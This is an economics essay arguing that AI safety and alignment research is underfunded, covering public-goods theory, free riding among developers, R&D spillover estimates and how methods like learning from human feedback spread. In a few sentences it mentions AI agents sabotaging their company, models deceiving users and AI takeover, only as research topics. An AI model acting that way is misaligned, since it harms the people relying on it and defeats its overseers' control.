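# AI alignment research as an underprovided public good

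## Public goods, externalities and the case that safety research is underprovided

AI safety research is meant to lower the risk of serious harm from AI systems. One part, alignment research, aims to make systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Other work involves testing models for dangerous abilities and looking for ways to keep control of a model that nobody fully trusts. Universities, non-profit groups, government institutes and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) all do some of this research. Many of these researchers worry most about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm so large that no company could pay for it, up to and including human extinction.

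Economists have a general reason to expect too little safety research. Companies pay for things that earn them money or spare them losses, and most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would go to people who paid nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Adam Smith applied the same reasoning in 1776 when he assigned to the state works that would benefit a whole society but never repay the person who built them. In 1848, John Stuart Mill gave the example of lighthouses, which nobody would build out of self-interest because nobody can make passing ships pay a toll.

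### The terms

A good is *non-rival* when one party's use of it leaves as much for everyone else, as with a symphony that any number of people can enjoy. A good is *non-excludable* when nobody can keep people who did not pay from benefiting, as when a streetlight that one homeowner pays for also lights the pavement for her neighbours. A *public good* has both properties, and national defence is the textbook case. Many goods have only one. A cinema screening is usually non-rival, because one more viewer takes nothing away from the others, but the cinema can turn people away at the door. Fish in the open sea are non-excludable, because anyone can catch them, but each catch leaves fewer for everyone else.

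Technology and law can move these boundaries. Radio broadcasts used to be open to anyone who tuned in, but broadcasters can now shut out people who do not pay. Scientific ideas are non-rival, but patents or secrecy can make them excludable for a time. A developer can keep the findings of its AI safety research to itself, at least for a while, but it cannot stop others from benefiting from the lower risk of human extinction that the research yields.

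An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people outside it and that no price reflects. Common examples are factory smoke, which harms people nearby, and a beekeeper's bees, which pollinate the orchard next door for free. In research, a *spillover* is the part of a finding's value that goes to others, such as rivals and customers, without payment to the finder. Suppose a bakery spends months developing a better loaf and the shop across the street copies it. If the recipe earns the bakery $20,000 and brings other bakers and their customers another $30,000, the spillover is $30,000. The recipe's *private return* (what it is worth to the party that paid for it) is $20,000, and its *social return* (what it is worth to everyone together) is $50,000.

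### Samuelson's condition

Paul Samuelson, the economist usually credited with the modern theory of public goods, worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should supply. He had non-rival goods in mind, and Richard Musgrave added non-excludability as a criterion a few years later. Samuelson's examples, in a 1955 paper excerpted in Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods*, were national defence and an outdoor circus.

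With an ordinary good such as bread, each person buys until one more loaf is worth just its price to that person. A public good needs a different rule, because one unit serves everybody at once and so everybody's valuation counts toward it. Supply is right when

$$MB_1(G) + MB_2(G) + \dots + MB_n(G) = MC(G)$$

Here $G$ is the amount supplied, $MB_i(G)$ is the most that person $i$ would give up for one more unit (the marginal benefit), and $MC(G)$ is what one more unit costs (the marginal cost). Another unit is worth having as long as the sum on the left is larger than $MC(G)$. A person who decides alone counts only their own benefit and stops where $MB_i(G) = MC(G)$. If each extra unit brings less benefit than the one before, too little is supplied.

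Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, which holds when the taxes that pay for the good do not distort the economy. Because real taxes do distort it, a dollar of public spending usually costs society somewhat more than a dollar.

### Three developers and one project

Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and is worth $6 million to each of three developers. Together they value it at $18 million, so by Samuelson's test somebody should carry it out. Yet any developer that paid for it alone would lose $4 million. Splitting the cost equally would leave all three better off, but each would gain more if the others paid. The table shows one developer's result, assuming that those who pay split the cost equally and that the project goes ahead if anyone pays.

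| Other developers that pay | Result of paying too | Result of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$4 million | $0 |
| One | +$1 million | +$6 million |
| Both | +$2.7 million | +$6 million |

Waiting is the better choice in every row, so all three wait and forgo a net gain of $8 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would.

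The result depends on the assumption that nobody can make a binding conditional promise. Under a contract that funds the project only if all three developers pay, each signature would be decisive, so a developer would gain $2.7 million by signing and nothing by refusing. Such a contract is hard to reach because two developers could split the bill and each still come out $1 million ahead, so the third has reason to hold out and see whether they do.

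Nor does a public good always go unfunded. The following list has four possible projects, the second of which is the one above.

| Project | Worth to each developer | Worth to all three |
|---|---|---|
| A | $12 million | $36 million |
| B | $6 million | $18 million |
| C | $4 million | $12 million |
| D | $2 million | $6 million |

At $10 million each, projects A, B and C are all worth funding for the three developers as a group, but only A is worth its price to a single developer. The developers therefore spend $10 million when $30 million would be right. Research is underprovided when its supply is below the level at which one more dollar of research would bring one dollar of benefit. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" when one member gains enough to provide the good whatever the others do, as with project A. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Examining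 AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that powerful states might be in that position on AI safety, but add that states acting separately could also contribute to a race between them.

These figures include only the effects on developers. If the general public would pay $200 million for the reduction in risk from project B, the project's social return rises to $218 million, but each developer's calculation stays the same.

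Real people free ride less than the theory predicts. In a typical laboratory game, ten students each receive €10 and decide in private how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all put in everything, each leaves with €20, but a student who keeps his €10 while the others put in everything leaves with €28. Purely self-interested players would therefore put in nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that total contributions are typically 40% to 60% of the best outcome for the group, and that they fall as the game repeats and rise when players can talk face to face. Frontier developers are few and can talk to one another, which probably helps, but they also answer to investors and have far more at stake than the students do.

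### The argument applied to safety research

For AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. Lower catastrophic risk benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it.
2. The findings of safety research spill over to rivals and customers.
3. A developer therefore captures only a small share of what its safety research is worth.
4. Developers fund research only up to its private return.

So developers do too little of it.

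Versions of this argument have been around for some years. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) claims that the safety of AI systems is a public good and uses training data as the example. A developer can wait for a rival to collect the data that make models safer. Blomquist and colleagues write that a company pays for safety out of its own budget but cannot fully capture the benefits.

The most widely backed statement is more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists market failures among the obstacles to managing AI risk. It is the second edition of a review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts guided it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse,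 delayed or hard to trace. Many of the possible harms fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to pay for research that would reduce them. The report gives the example of an AI system that lets people create intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

Bengio and colleagues add that competition and uncertain liability make the problem worse. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less careful one, and governments face a similar choice when they suspect that other countries are not taking comparable precautions. It is unclear whether existing liability law can correct these incentives, since victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders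 and users.

This argument rests on externalities and competition and would hold even if no findings leaked to rivals, but it is mostly theoretical. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) drew on studies of other industries with high fixed costs and strong competition, and acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

### What each premise leaves to settle

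The premise about catastrophic risk depends on whether lower risk is non-rival and non-excludable, and for some harms it plainly is not. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of chatbots that present invented claims as fact. This unreliability slows sales to banks and other demanding customers, so competition pushes developers to fix it. Work on preventing catastrophes brings no such dependable reward, because catastrophes are rare and uncertain.

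On spillovers, the open question is how much of a finding's value its discoverer keeps. The answer may differ between kinds of research. Trout separates small improvements to established methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, from exploratory work that might require new ways of building AI systems altogether. He suspects that the exploratory work is the part in short supply, because its costs come up front and its results are easy for others to use. (Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, partly as a way to make developers pay jointly for safety research.)

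It does not follow from the first two premises alone that a developer captures only a *small* share of the value of its research. A developer might share its findings with the whole world and still keep half their value. Much depends on the internalized share, the fraction of a catastrophe's social cost that a developer counts as its own when making decisions. If the fourth premise is right about how developers behave, any share below 100% leads to some shortfall in research. The size of the share determines whether the shortfall is large enough to matter.

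The premise about funding has to account for the safety research that developers do pay for, partly for commercial reasons. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) draws on the economics of product safety, in which markets reward safe products, but less so when customers cannot find out how likely a failure is or how much it would cost them.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) formalizes this argument with a model in which one AI provider sells access to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm then chooses how much safety training to add for its own use, and then how much to produce. The provider's investment lowers every firm's costs from accidents, but the provider recovers only part of that gain through the fees. It may therefore invest too little, while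 the competing firms generally invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit.

That is a simple case of the spillover argument, in which profit is the only motive but some safety investment still occurs. However, Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and models smaller accidents, such as toxic output or unqualified legal advice. A firm will pay a provider to prevent those accidents, but it has much less reason to pay for the survival of people who are not its customers.

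Even if all four premises hold, showing that too little is spent on safety research requires comparing the value of averting a catastrophe with what developers and other funders now spend. Expert opinion is a weak substitute for that comparison. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority, and he interprets the details as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. But respondents can want more safety research without knowing whether the next dollar spent on it would bring a dollar of benefit.

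The argument also treats the price of research as fixed, but AI systems that do research labor cheaply would lower it. At lower prices, developers will fund more research, but society should also want more of it. If each project on the list above cost $5 million instead of $10 million, single developers would fund A and B, but D would also become worth doing, so two worthwhile projects would still go unfunded. At $1 million each, single developers would fund all four, and the shortfall on this list would disappear. A shortfall could remain if cheap labor also made new projects feasible, or if research still required something that such labor could not replace, such as a check of the results that outsiders have reason to trust.

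## Whether lower catastrophic risk is a public good

The first premise is that lower catastrophic risk benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. How far that is true depends on whether "AI safety" means a lower chance of catastrophe, the knowledge of how to lower that chance, or the safety of one company's product.

### Three meanings of "AI safety"

| Meaning | Usual class | What would change the class |
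|---|---|---|
| A lower chance of catastrophe | Public good | Harm that stays in one place, or protection that people can buy for themselves |
| Knowledge of how to lower that chance | *Club good* (non-rival but excludable) while secret, public good once published | Publication and leaks in one direction, secrecy and patents in the other |
| The safety of one company's product | Club good, or private good (rival and excludable) | Free release of the model |

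A lower risk of human extinction is a public good, since extinction would spare nobody. Protection against lesser catastrophes can be private. A bank, for example, can buy defences against cyberattacks by AI systems that protect its own network but do little for a hospital. The better people can protect themselves in this way, the weaker the case for treating lower catastrophic risk as a public good.

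A developer can withhold a safety finding from the public and share it only with chosen partners. The finding is then a club good, like an academic journal available only to subscribers. Blomquist and colleagues, who give the journal example, expect such restrictions to be temporary. They also point out that the inputs to safety research are scarce. A specialist cannot spend the same hours working for two developers.

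A company only has to make a chatbot reliable once for every subscriber to benefit, so its reliability is a club good. The computing time used for each answer is a private good. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and its reliability becomes a public good.

One piece of research can produce all three. A method that stops a model from deceiving its users may improve a product, add to knowledge and slightly lower the chance of a catastrophe.

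### How individual efforts combine

Even when a good is plainly public, it matters how many parties have to contribute. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with the defence of a city. If every builder adds to the strength of one wall, total effort counts. If attackers will climb over the wall at its lowest point, only the weakest link counts. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters, which is the best-shot case. With $x_i$ for what party $i$ contributes and $X$ for the safety that everyone receives, the rules are

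$$X_{\text{total}} = x_1 + \dots + x_n, \qquad X_{\text{best}} = \max_i x_i, \qquad X_{\text{weakest}} = \min_i x_i$$

The weakest-link formula appears in this form in a short correction to the 1983 paper, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*.

Barrett's 2007 book on global public goods, *Why cooperate?*, sorts problems between states in the same way. Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009) goes through the examples. One country with the right missile could divert an asteroid for everybody. Polio will disappear only if every country does its part. Slowing climate change takes the combined effort of many countries but not all, since a country like Monaco emits too little to matter.

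AI safety has problems of each type. Many groups test models for flaws, and each finds some that the others missed, so their efforts add up. A general alignment method that any developer could adopt would only need to be discovered once, so its discovery is a best-shot good. If one careless developer releases a model that causes a catastrophe, the care taken by all the others will not have prevented it.

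### Why free riding differs

The earlier example had three developers and four projects, and each project here counts as one unit of safety. The first unit is worth $12 million to each developer, the second $6 million, the third $4 million and the fourth $2 million. A unit of effort costs a developer $10 million.

| How efforts combine | Cost of one more unit of safety | Units worth supplying | Units supplied without an agreement |
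|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $10 million | 3 | 1 |
| Best shot | $10 million | 3, all by the same developer | 1 |
| Weakest link | $30 million | 1 | 1 or 0 |

The earlier example is the total-effort case. One developer buys the first unit and the other two free ride, although each could supply a unit under an agreement.

In the best-shot case, the developers cannot divide the work like that, because units from different developers do not add up. One developer would have to spend $30 million to gain $22 million for itself, so the others would have to cover part of the cost. Duplication also costs more. If two developers each buy a first unit without knowing about the other, the group gets a second unit worth $18 million in the total-effort case, but in the best-shot case the extra $10 million buys nothing.

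In the weakest-link case, developers have much less reason to free ride. A developer that saves its $10 million reduces safety to zero for everyone and loses its own $12 million benefit. Each unit of safety costs more here because all three developers must pay for it, so only one unit is worth buying. But each developer will pay only if it expects the others to pay. If they distrust one another, none of them pays, and none could improve the outcome by paying alone.

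This assumes that the three developers are alike. Varian shows that when parties differ, the one with the most to gain per dollar of effort determines the level of safety in the total-effort and best-shot cases, and the one with the least to gain determines it in the weakest-link case. Suppose the third developer values the first unit at only $8 million. The unit is still worth supplying, since its total value is $32 million and it costs $30 million, but the third developer would lose $2 million by taking part and so stays out. The other two would gain $2 million each, so they could cover its loss and still benefit.

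They may have a further reason to do so. Trout argues that one serious accident could make the public lose trust in the whole industry and bring on an "AI winter", a long collapse in AI development. However, a payment works only if the careless party then takes care, and others may be unable to check whether it does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that a country could sign a safety agreement and carry on in secret through classified programmes or private companies.

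The number of developers also affects risk. In Varian's model, newcomers tend to make a total-effort system more reliable, since one of them may find safety cheap, but a weakest-link system less reliable, since one of them may find it expensive. Trout cites the *unilateralist's curse*, in which each added party that acts on its own judgment, even a well-meaning one, raises the odds that somebody makes a harmful mistake. If each developer had a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 23% with five developers and 40% with ten.

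Laboratory evidence supports the ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted the least free riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-shot case, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. But their players moved in turn, which in Varian's model rules out the weakest-link outcome where everyone waits, because the first player knows the other will match a reasonable effort. Developers often cannot see what precautions their rivals take, so the weakest-link case is probably harder for them than for the laboratory players.

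### Discovery and adoption

Discovering an alignment method can be a best-shot good, and using it can be close to a weakest-link good. Suppose each of three developers independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and a new method cuts this to 1% for any developer that adopts it.

| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No developer uses the method | 27% |
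| Two developers use it | 12% |
| Two developers use a perfected version with no remaining risk | 10% |
| All three use the original version | 3% |

This is not a pure weakest-link problem, because adoption by two developers already lowers the total risk a lot. But once those two have adopted the method, perfecting it lowers the total risk by only two more percentage points, while persuading the third developer to use the existing version lowers it by nine. Further research cannot bring the total risk below 10% if the third developer ignores it.

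Research can still make a method easier to adopt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use techniques with a low *safety tax*, meaning that they are simple to implement and barely reduce the model's general capability. Its technique adds synthetic text to developers' existing training data and needs no new algorithm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs, with a similar aim. For instance, an AI agent that explains its reasoning in readable form may be slower than one that does not. Removing the delay would remove one reason to drop the explanations.

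The Montreal Protocol is the treaty that protected the ozone layer. By Anomaly's account, the chemicals it restricted had inexpensive substitutes, and it threatened countries that stayed out with trade sanctions once enough others had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without contributing, and clean energy was expensive at the time. A safety method with a low alignment tax would resemble the cheap substitutes, but a developer that gained nothing from it might still need outside pressure to adopt it.

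### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues give the fullest treatment of AI safety as a *global* public good, one whose benefits reach every country. The sixteen authors, from institutions in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, offer a research agenda instead of specific policies. They separate the good itself, such as safe and controllable AI systems, from the tools for providing it, such as technical standards and tests. The tools can be rival or excludable even when the good is neither. A government might keep a testing method to itself to stay ahead of other countries, although sharing it would make everyone safer.

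They also find that international statements differ on what the public good is. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 applied the term to AI safety, which they described mainly in terms of technical measures and verification. The Manhattan Declaration, signed the same month, focuses on scientific understanding of AI. A Chinese report presented in Shanghai that July emphasises the ability to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body names several goods.

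Blomquist and colleagues conclude from nuclear safety that protection can start within one country. The accident at Three Mile Island led to safety improvements in the United States first and contributed to international standards later. They suggest that national AI rules could likewise become building blocks for global ones. This plan is reasonable for harms that a country can survive and learn from, but less so for a catastrophe that it cannot recover from. They also expect safety measures to be far harder to add after deployment.

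Their weakest-link example is public health. A disease can start anywhere and cross borders, so surveillance has to cover every country. They argue that AI likewise needs basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys it. Some countries may object that safety requirements for AI would hold back their industries. Developing countries had the same fear about limits on emissions, and climate negotiations produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

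The authors admit that calling safety a public good could do harm. If safety is everyone's job, the few companies and states able to provide it may feel less responsible. Companies may also invest less in safety research if they expect to have to give away their findings. States guard their sovereignty, and wealthy ones have used the language of shared goods to impose the same duties on all states for problems that they themselves did most to create.

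Barrett's book at one point calls the protection of human rights a global public good. In a review of the book, Anomaly objects that calling something a public good is persuasive only when people recognise it as beneficial whatever their moral views. Avoiding extinction comes much closer to passing that test than some of the goods that Blomquist and colleagues list, such as human autonomy and dignity, which may fail because people disagree about what autonomy and dignity require.

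### Safety as product quality

Much of what developers call safety work makes their products better, which gives customers a reason to pay for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes safety as "itself an aspect of performance", since nobody wants an unsafe agent. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the example of autonomous vehicles, which few people would buy unless they were capable and safe. Even *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, which calls AI safety a public good, accepts that a careful developer's disadvantage depends on how safety affects consumer behavior.

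The objection holds for failures that hurt the buyer. Someone who buys a car will pay for airbags, but probably less for a bonnet that is gentler on pedestrians. In a catastrophe, nearly everyone at risk is, like the pedestrian, someone other than the buyer. A bank that pays for a reliable chatbot has little reason to pay extra for one that is slightly less likely to cause a global disaster. It can free ride as easily as a developer can, because it gets almost the same protection if other customers pay instead.

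Research to improve product quality could still lower catastrophic risk as a by-product, if it solves both problems. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), some safety problems shrink as models become more capable, while others worsen or appear for the first time. The paper advises safety researchers to work on the problems that ordinary progress will not solve, and the public-good argument is strongest for that work. The argument is much weaker for "safety research" in the broad sense, a label that *Safetywashing* says is often given by default to whatever safety teams publish.

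### Methods that also raise capability

A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and a more useful model may bring new dangers or encourage developers to move faster. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement the "safety-capability paradox". They think work such as incident response, access controls and shutdown mechanisms is easy to separate from capability. Their list of entangled work includes technical alignment research itself, reliability improvements and methods for supervising advanced models.

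*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) concludes that a better score on a safety measure does not necessarily mean less risk overall. Suppose a method would by itself lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, but it also adds capability that raises the chance by 1.5 points. The public benefit is then a reduction of half a point. If the added capability raised the chance by 3 points, the method would be a public harm, and a market that rewards capability would supply too much of it. The paper therefore recommends that safety researchers report the effects of their work on general capability, which it calls "capabilities externalities", and preferably avoid them.

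*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) turns this into a funding rule. It states that there is no standard boundary between alignment and capability research, and proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured leakage into capability stays below a threshold. In its model, more leakage is tolerable when dangerous systems are far off, and less when much safety work remains. A funder would need a reliable measure of leakage before the research is finished, which would be hard to get for exploratory work.

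Safety methods may also change how fast developers go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI labs that race for a prize while sharing the risk of disaster. When safety effort becomes 25% more effective, the racing labs increase the share of their resources they devote to research from 50% to 61%, which cancels part of the gain, though risk still falls to 66%. If the labs instead follow a common rule, the same improvement lowers the risk from 5.8% to 4.9%. These results depend on assumed numbers and are not forecasts, but in this model, whether labs race or follow a common rule affects risk far more than the better safety method does. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a model of the trade-off between safety and performance, also suggests that technical safety research may not be enough by itself.

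A final dispute concerns misuse. An alignment method gives whoever controls a model, possibly a censor or a criminal, finer control over its behaviour. *Position* (2026) warns of this danger but rejects a halt to alignment research, because unaligned systems already harm people and could do much worse as they act with more autonomy. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the balance between misalignment and misuse as an empirical question whose answer can vary by method. It favours looking for techniques that would prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over a model's behaviour, and it recommends that alignment papers briefly assess how irresponsible or malicious people could use the method.

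## How much of a safety finding's value its discoverer keeps

A developer that finds a better safety method can publish it, keep it secret or sell access to a model that uses it. The second premise of the underprovision argument is that much of the value goes to rivals and customers in all three cases. Economists explained why this should be true of research in general long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

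### Why companies underfund research

In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that companies would spend too little on basic science. A company counts only the results it can use or sell, and nobody can predict where basic science will turn out to be useful. One of his examples was Wallace Carothers, a chemist at DuPont, whose work on long-chain molecules began with no practical aim and led to nylon. DuPont was well placed to profit from nylon because it already made many kinds of chemicals. A company with a narrower range of products would be more likely to see others profit from its discoveries.

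Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) extended the argument to research of all kinds. Research is risky, and a company can hardly insure itself against failure, because a policy that paid out for failed projects would weaken the incentive to succeed. Large companies can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this only a partial solution.

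Findings are also hard to keep secret. Using a finding tends to reveal at least part of it, and employees take what they know to their next job. Patents cover only some of a finding's value. If tests show that a metal resists heat, everyone who later uses the metal at high temperatures benefits from that finding, as does an inventor who goes on to test related metals. No patent system could charge each of them the right amount. Selling a finding is also hard, because buyers have to hear it to judge its value, and then they no longer need to pay for it.

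A finding costs almost nothing to reuse, so ideally everyone would have it for free. Any price that rewards the discoverer also keeps some people from using it.

Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research. Such work is likely to earn its funder money only if others cannot use it, but keeping it from them makes research in general less efficient.

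Even a perfect patent would not always give the inventor the full value of an invention. Suppose a competitive industry makes a product for $60. An invention that cuts the cost to $55 lets the inventor charge a royalty of $5. The price stays at $60 and the inventor takes the whole gain. If the invention cuts the cost to $10, the inventor may earn more by charging a royalty below $50, so that the price falls and people buy more. Customers then get part of the gain. Arrow tentatively took this as a sign that markets are biased against major inventions.

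### Estimates for research in general

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2% of the social value of their innovations. He compared productivity growth in American business from 1948 to 2001 with the profits producers made from it, and concluded that consumers received nearly all the gain. His figure covers all technological progress, including progress that no single company paid for, so it doesn't measure the return on an additional dollar of a company's research.

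Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated that return in 2013, using data on listed American companies. This was difficult because one company's research gives others knowledge to build on but also lets the company take their customers, which economists call *business stealing*. If business stealing were the larger effect, companies might do too much research.

To separate the benefit of shared knowledge from the harm of competition, they used patents to measure how close each pair of companies was in technology, and sales to measure how close it was in the market. A maker of cameras and a maker of medical scanners might patent similar imaging technology but sell to different customers. If the scanner company does better when the camera company spends more on research, the likely reason is that it learned from that research. If two companies share a market but not a technology,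 research by one mostly hurts the other.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2015 and a sample of 1,985 companies instead of 705. They also used differences in tax credits for research, which change how much companies spend for reasons unrelated to their prospects, to check that the spending caused the effects. They then calculated the two returns as

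$$\text{social return} = \frac{Y}{G}\,(e_{\text{own}} + e_{\text{others}}) = 2.345 \times (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7\%$$

$$\text{private return} = \frac{Y}{G}\,(e_{\text{own}} + e_{\text{taken}}) = 2.345 \times (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6\%$$

Here $Y/G$ is the ratio of a typical company's output to its accumulated research. The other terms measure how strongly research raises the company's own output ($e_{\text{own}}$), others' output through shared knowledge ($e_{\text{others}}$), and the business the company takes from rivals ($e_{\text{taken}}$).

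The private return is 24% of the social return, but about three-quarters of the private return is business taken from rivals, which adds nothing to total output. So only 6% of the output that research adds arises inside the company that paid for it.

| Estimate | Social return | Private return | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) | 55.0% | 20.7% | 2.7 |
| Lucking and colleagues | 57.7% | 13.6% | 4.2 |

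The gap between the social and private returns to research has probably not widened, although an earlier version of *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, found some sign that it had. Their year-by-year estimates put the social return at 64% in 1985 and 61% in 2015, and the private return at 15% and 18%, which they regard as broadly stable. The precise ratio depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that all companies are the same size and have the same links to one another. But a social return several times the private one is strong evidence that companies underfund research in general.

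### Why safety research may differ

These estimates count output and profits, so they would miss the social return to research that prevents a catastrophe, which could be enormous. Suppose a safety finding is worth $10 million to its discoverer in better products and $30 million to rivals and customers. The discoverer keeps 25% of the value. If the finding also lowers the risk of catastrophe, and that reduction is worth $960 million to the public, the discoverer's share falls to 1%.

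That suggests the averages overstate the share of a safety finding's value that its discoverer keeps, but they could understate it for research on everyday reliability. A developer that fixes a common fault in its chatbot can win customers before its rivals catch up, and in a field that changes within months, a short lead may be worth a lot. Business stealing also matters, because if two developers each spend heavily to look slightly safer than the other, some of that spending only moves customers between them.

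The sample is another reason for caution, because it contains only companies that had applied for patents. Much AI safety research takes the form of papers, code and training methods, which may be harder to protect. Trout points out that economists find more spillovers from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other assets. That is a reason to expect large spillovers in AI safety, but nobody has measured them as Bloom and his co-authors did for research in general.

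### How safety methods spread

Learning from human feedback is the best-known example of a safety method that spread. In the 2017 version, people compare pairs of a system's attempts at a task, a second model learns to predict which attempt they prefer, and the system learns to make attempts that the second model predicts they will prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which were already competitors, developed this version together and published it. Developers later used the method to make chatbots more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers.

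Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) built on the 2017 paper. People write a list of principles, and the model criticises and revises its own answers using them. AI feedback then replaces many of the human judgments about which answers are harmful. The finding also spread as researchers moved between companies. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both papers, worked at OpenAI when the first appeared and later co-founded Anthropic.

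More recently, OpenAI researchers described deliberative alignment in a paper that Trout dates to January 2025. They trained models to recall written safety rules and reason about them before answering. Trout describes both this method and Constitutional AI as descendants of learning from human feedback, and notes that companies have refined these methods extensively and still rely on them for their most capable models. This research thus began in public at two companies and continued at a third, and OpenAI, one of the original two, later developed a further variant.

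Rivals can copy a safety finding without reading a paper about it or hiring someone who worked on it. Anyone who can use a chatbot can see how it handles a dangerous request, and a rival's engineers may be able to guess how its makers trained it. As Arrow pointed out, using a finding partly reveals it. Rivals learn more slowly about methods whose effects customers cannot see, such as a system that watches a company's own AI agents for signs of sabotage.

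These cases are a biased sample because all three methods reached the public, and nobody outside the companies can count the ones that stayed secret. The three methods also made products better, so rivals had a commercial reason to copy them. A method that only made a catastrophe less likely might spread more slowly, even if its discoverer gave it away. The spread of a method also doesn't show how much its discoverer earned first. Learning from human feedback helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, which was worth a great deal to the company even though competitors could use the same technique.

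Rivals also need some expertise of their own to use a published finding. Economists call this *absorptive capacity*, and Aghion describes the idea that a company can exploit its competitors' knowledge only by doing its own research. A developer with a good safety team can quickly test and adapt a published method, while one without may not notice it. This gives developers a private reason to do some safety research, since it helps them use everyone else's. But it also means that the least careful developers, whose adoption may matter most, are likely to benefit least from publication.

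### The cost of exploratory research

Spillovers discourage research most when a company must spend heavily before it knows whether it has found anything. This is why Trout suspects that exploratory safety research is in short supply. The costs of such research are also fixed, meaning that they do not depend on how many systems later use the result.

Suppose a new method for building AI systems that are safe by design would cost $100 million to find and would be worth $50 million to each of four equal developers. The discovery would be worth $200 million to the industry, but no developer could justify the cost from its own use. A monopolist could, because it would apply the method to the whole market. One of the four could also justify the cost if it could sell the method to the others, but Arrow's information problem makes this difficult, because buyers can't judge the method's value until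 they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. A developer could justify spending $5 million on a small refinement that adds $8 million to the value of its own model, even if it couldn't sell the refinement.

Trout argues that exploratory work remains to be done because the relevant fields are young. He dates serious work on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a neural network, to about 2020. Research on how to get useful work from an AI system that its operators do not trust is even newer. Many experts also doubt that refining today's methods will be enough for more capable systems, and want designs that developers can mathematically prove are safe.

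Trout admits that nobody knows what mix of refinement and exploration AI safety will need. His case rests on the general economics of research, so it seems to warrant only tentative confidence. If refinement turned out to be enough, developers would have commercial reasons to do much more of the necessary work.

### Selling safety to competing clients

Spillovers can also reduce investment in safety when the developer keeps full control of its model, because its clients may get more from the model's safety than they pay for. Tsoy models this with one provider and several client firms. In his example, competing travel agencies use the same AI model to answer customers. The model lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancellations, which damages the agencies' reputations.

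The provider pays for safety training before it bargains with each client over the fee. The clients then add training of their own, perhaps with their customer records, and decide how much to produce. Because the provider has already spent the money on safety when bargaining starts, this cost no longer affects what it can demand. It can charge more for a safer model, but each client keeps part of the gain. Suppose the provider's training would save each of five agencies $2 million it would otherwise spend on its own training. If the two sides split gains equally and the provider charges a subscription, it collects an extra $1 million from each agency. It will therefore spend at most $5 million on training that saves its clients $10 million.

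Tsoy's formulas give the size of the shortfall when clients still do some safety training themselves. With subscription fees, it is

$$\frac{n_{\text{market}}}{n_{\text{best}}} = \phi^{1/(1-\rho)}$$

Here $n_{\text{market}}$ is the amount of safety training the provider chooses, and $n_{\text{best}}$ is the amount that would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider's bargaining power, $\phi$, is the share of the gains it wins, and $\rho$ measures how well its general training data carries over to the clients' particular tasks. Both range from 0 to 1. If $\phi$ and $\rho$ are both 0.5, the provider does only a quarter of the best amount of training. Fees per use increase the shortfall because they discourage clients from using the model, which leaves the provider with less to gain.

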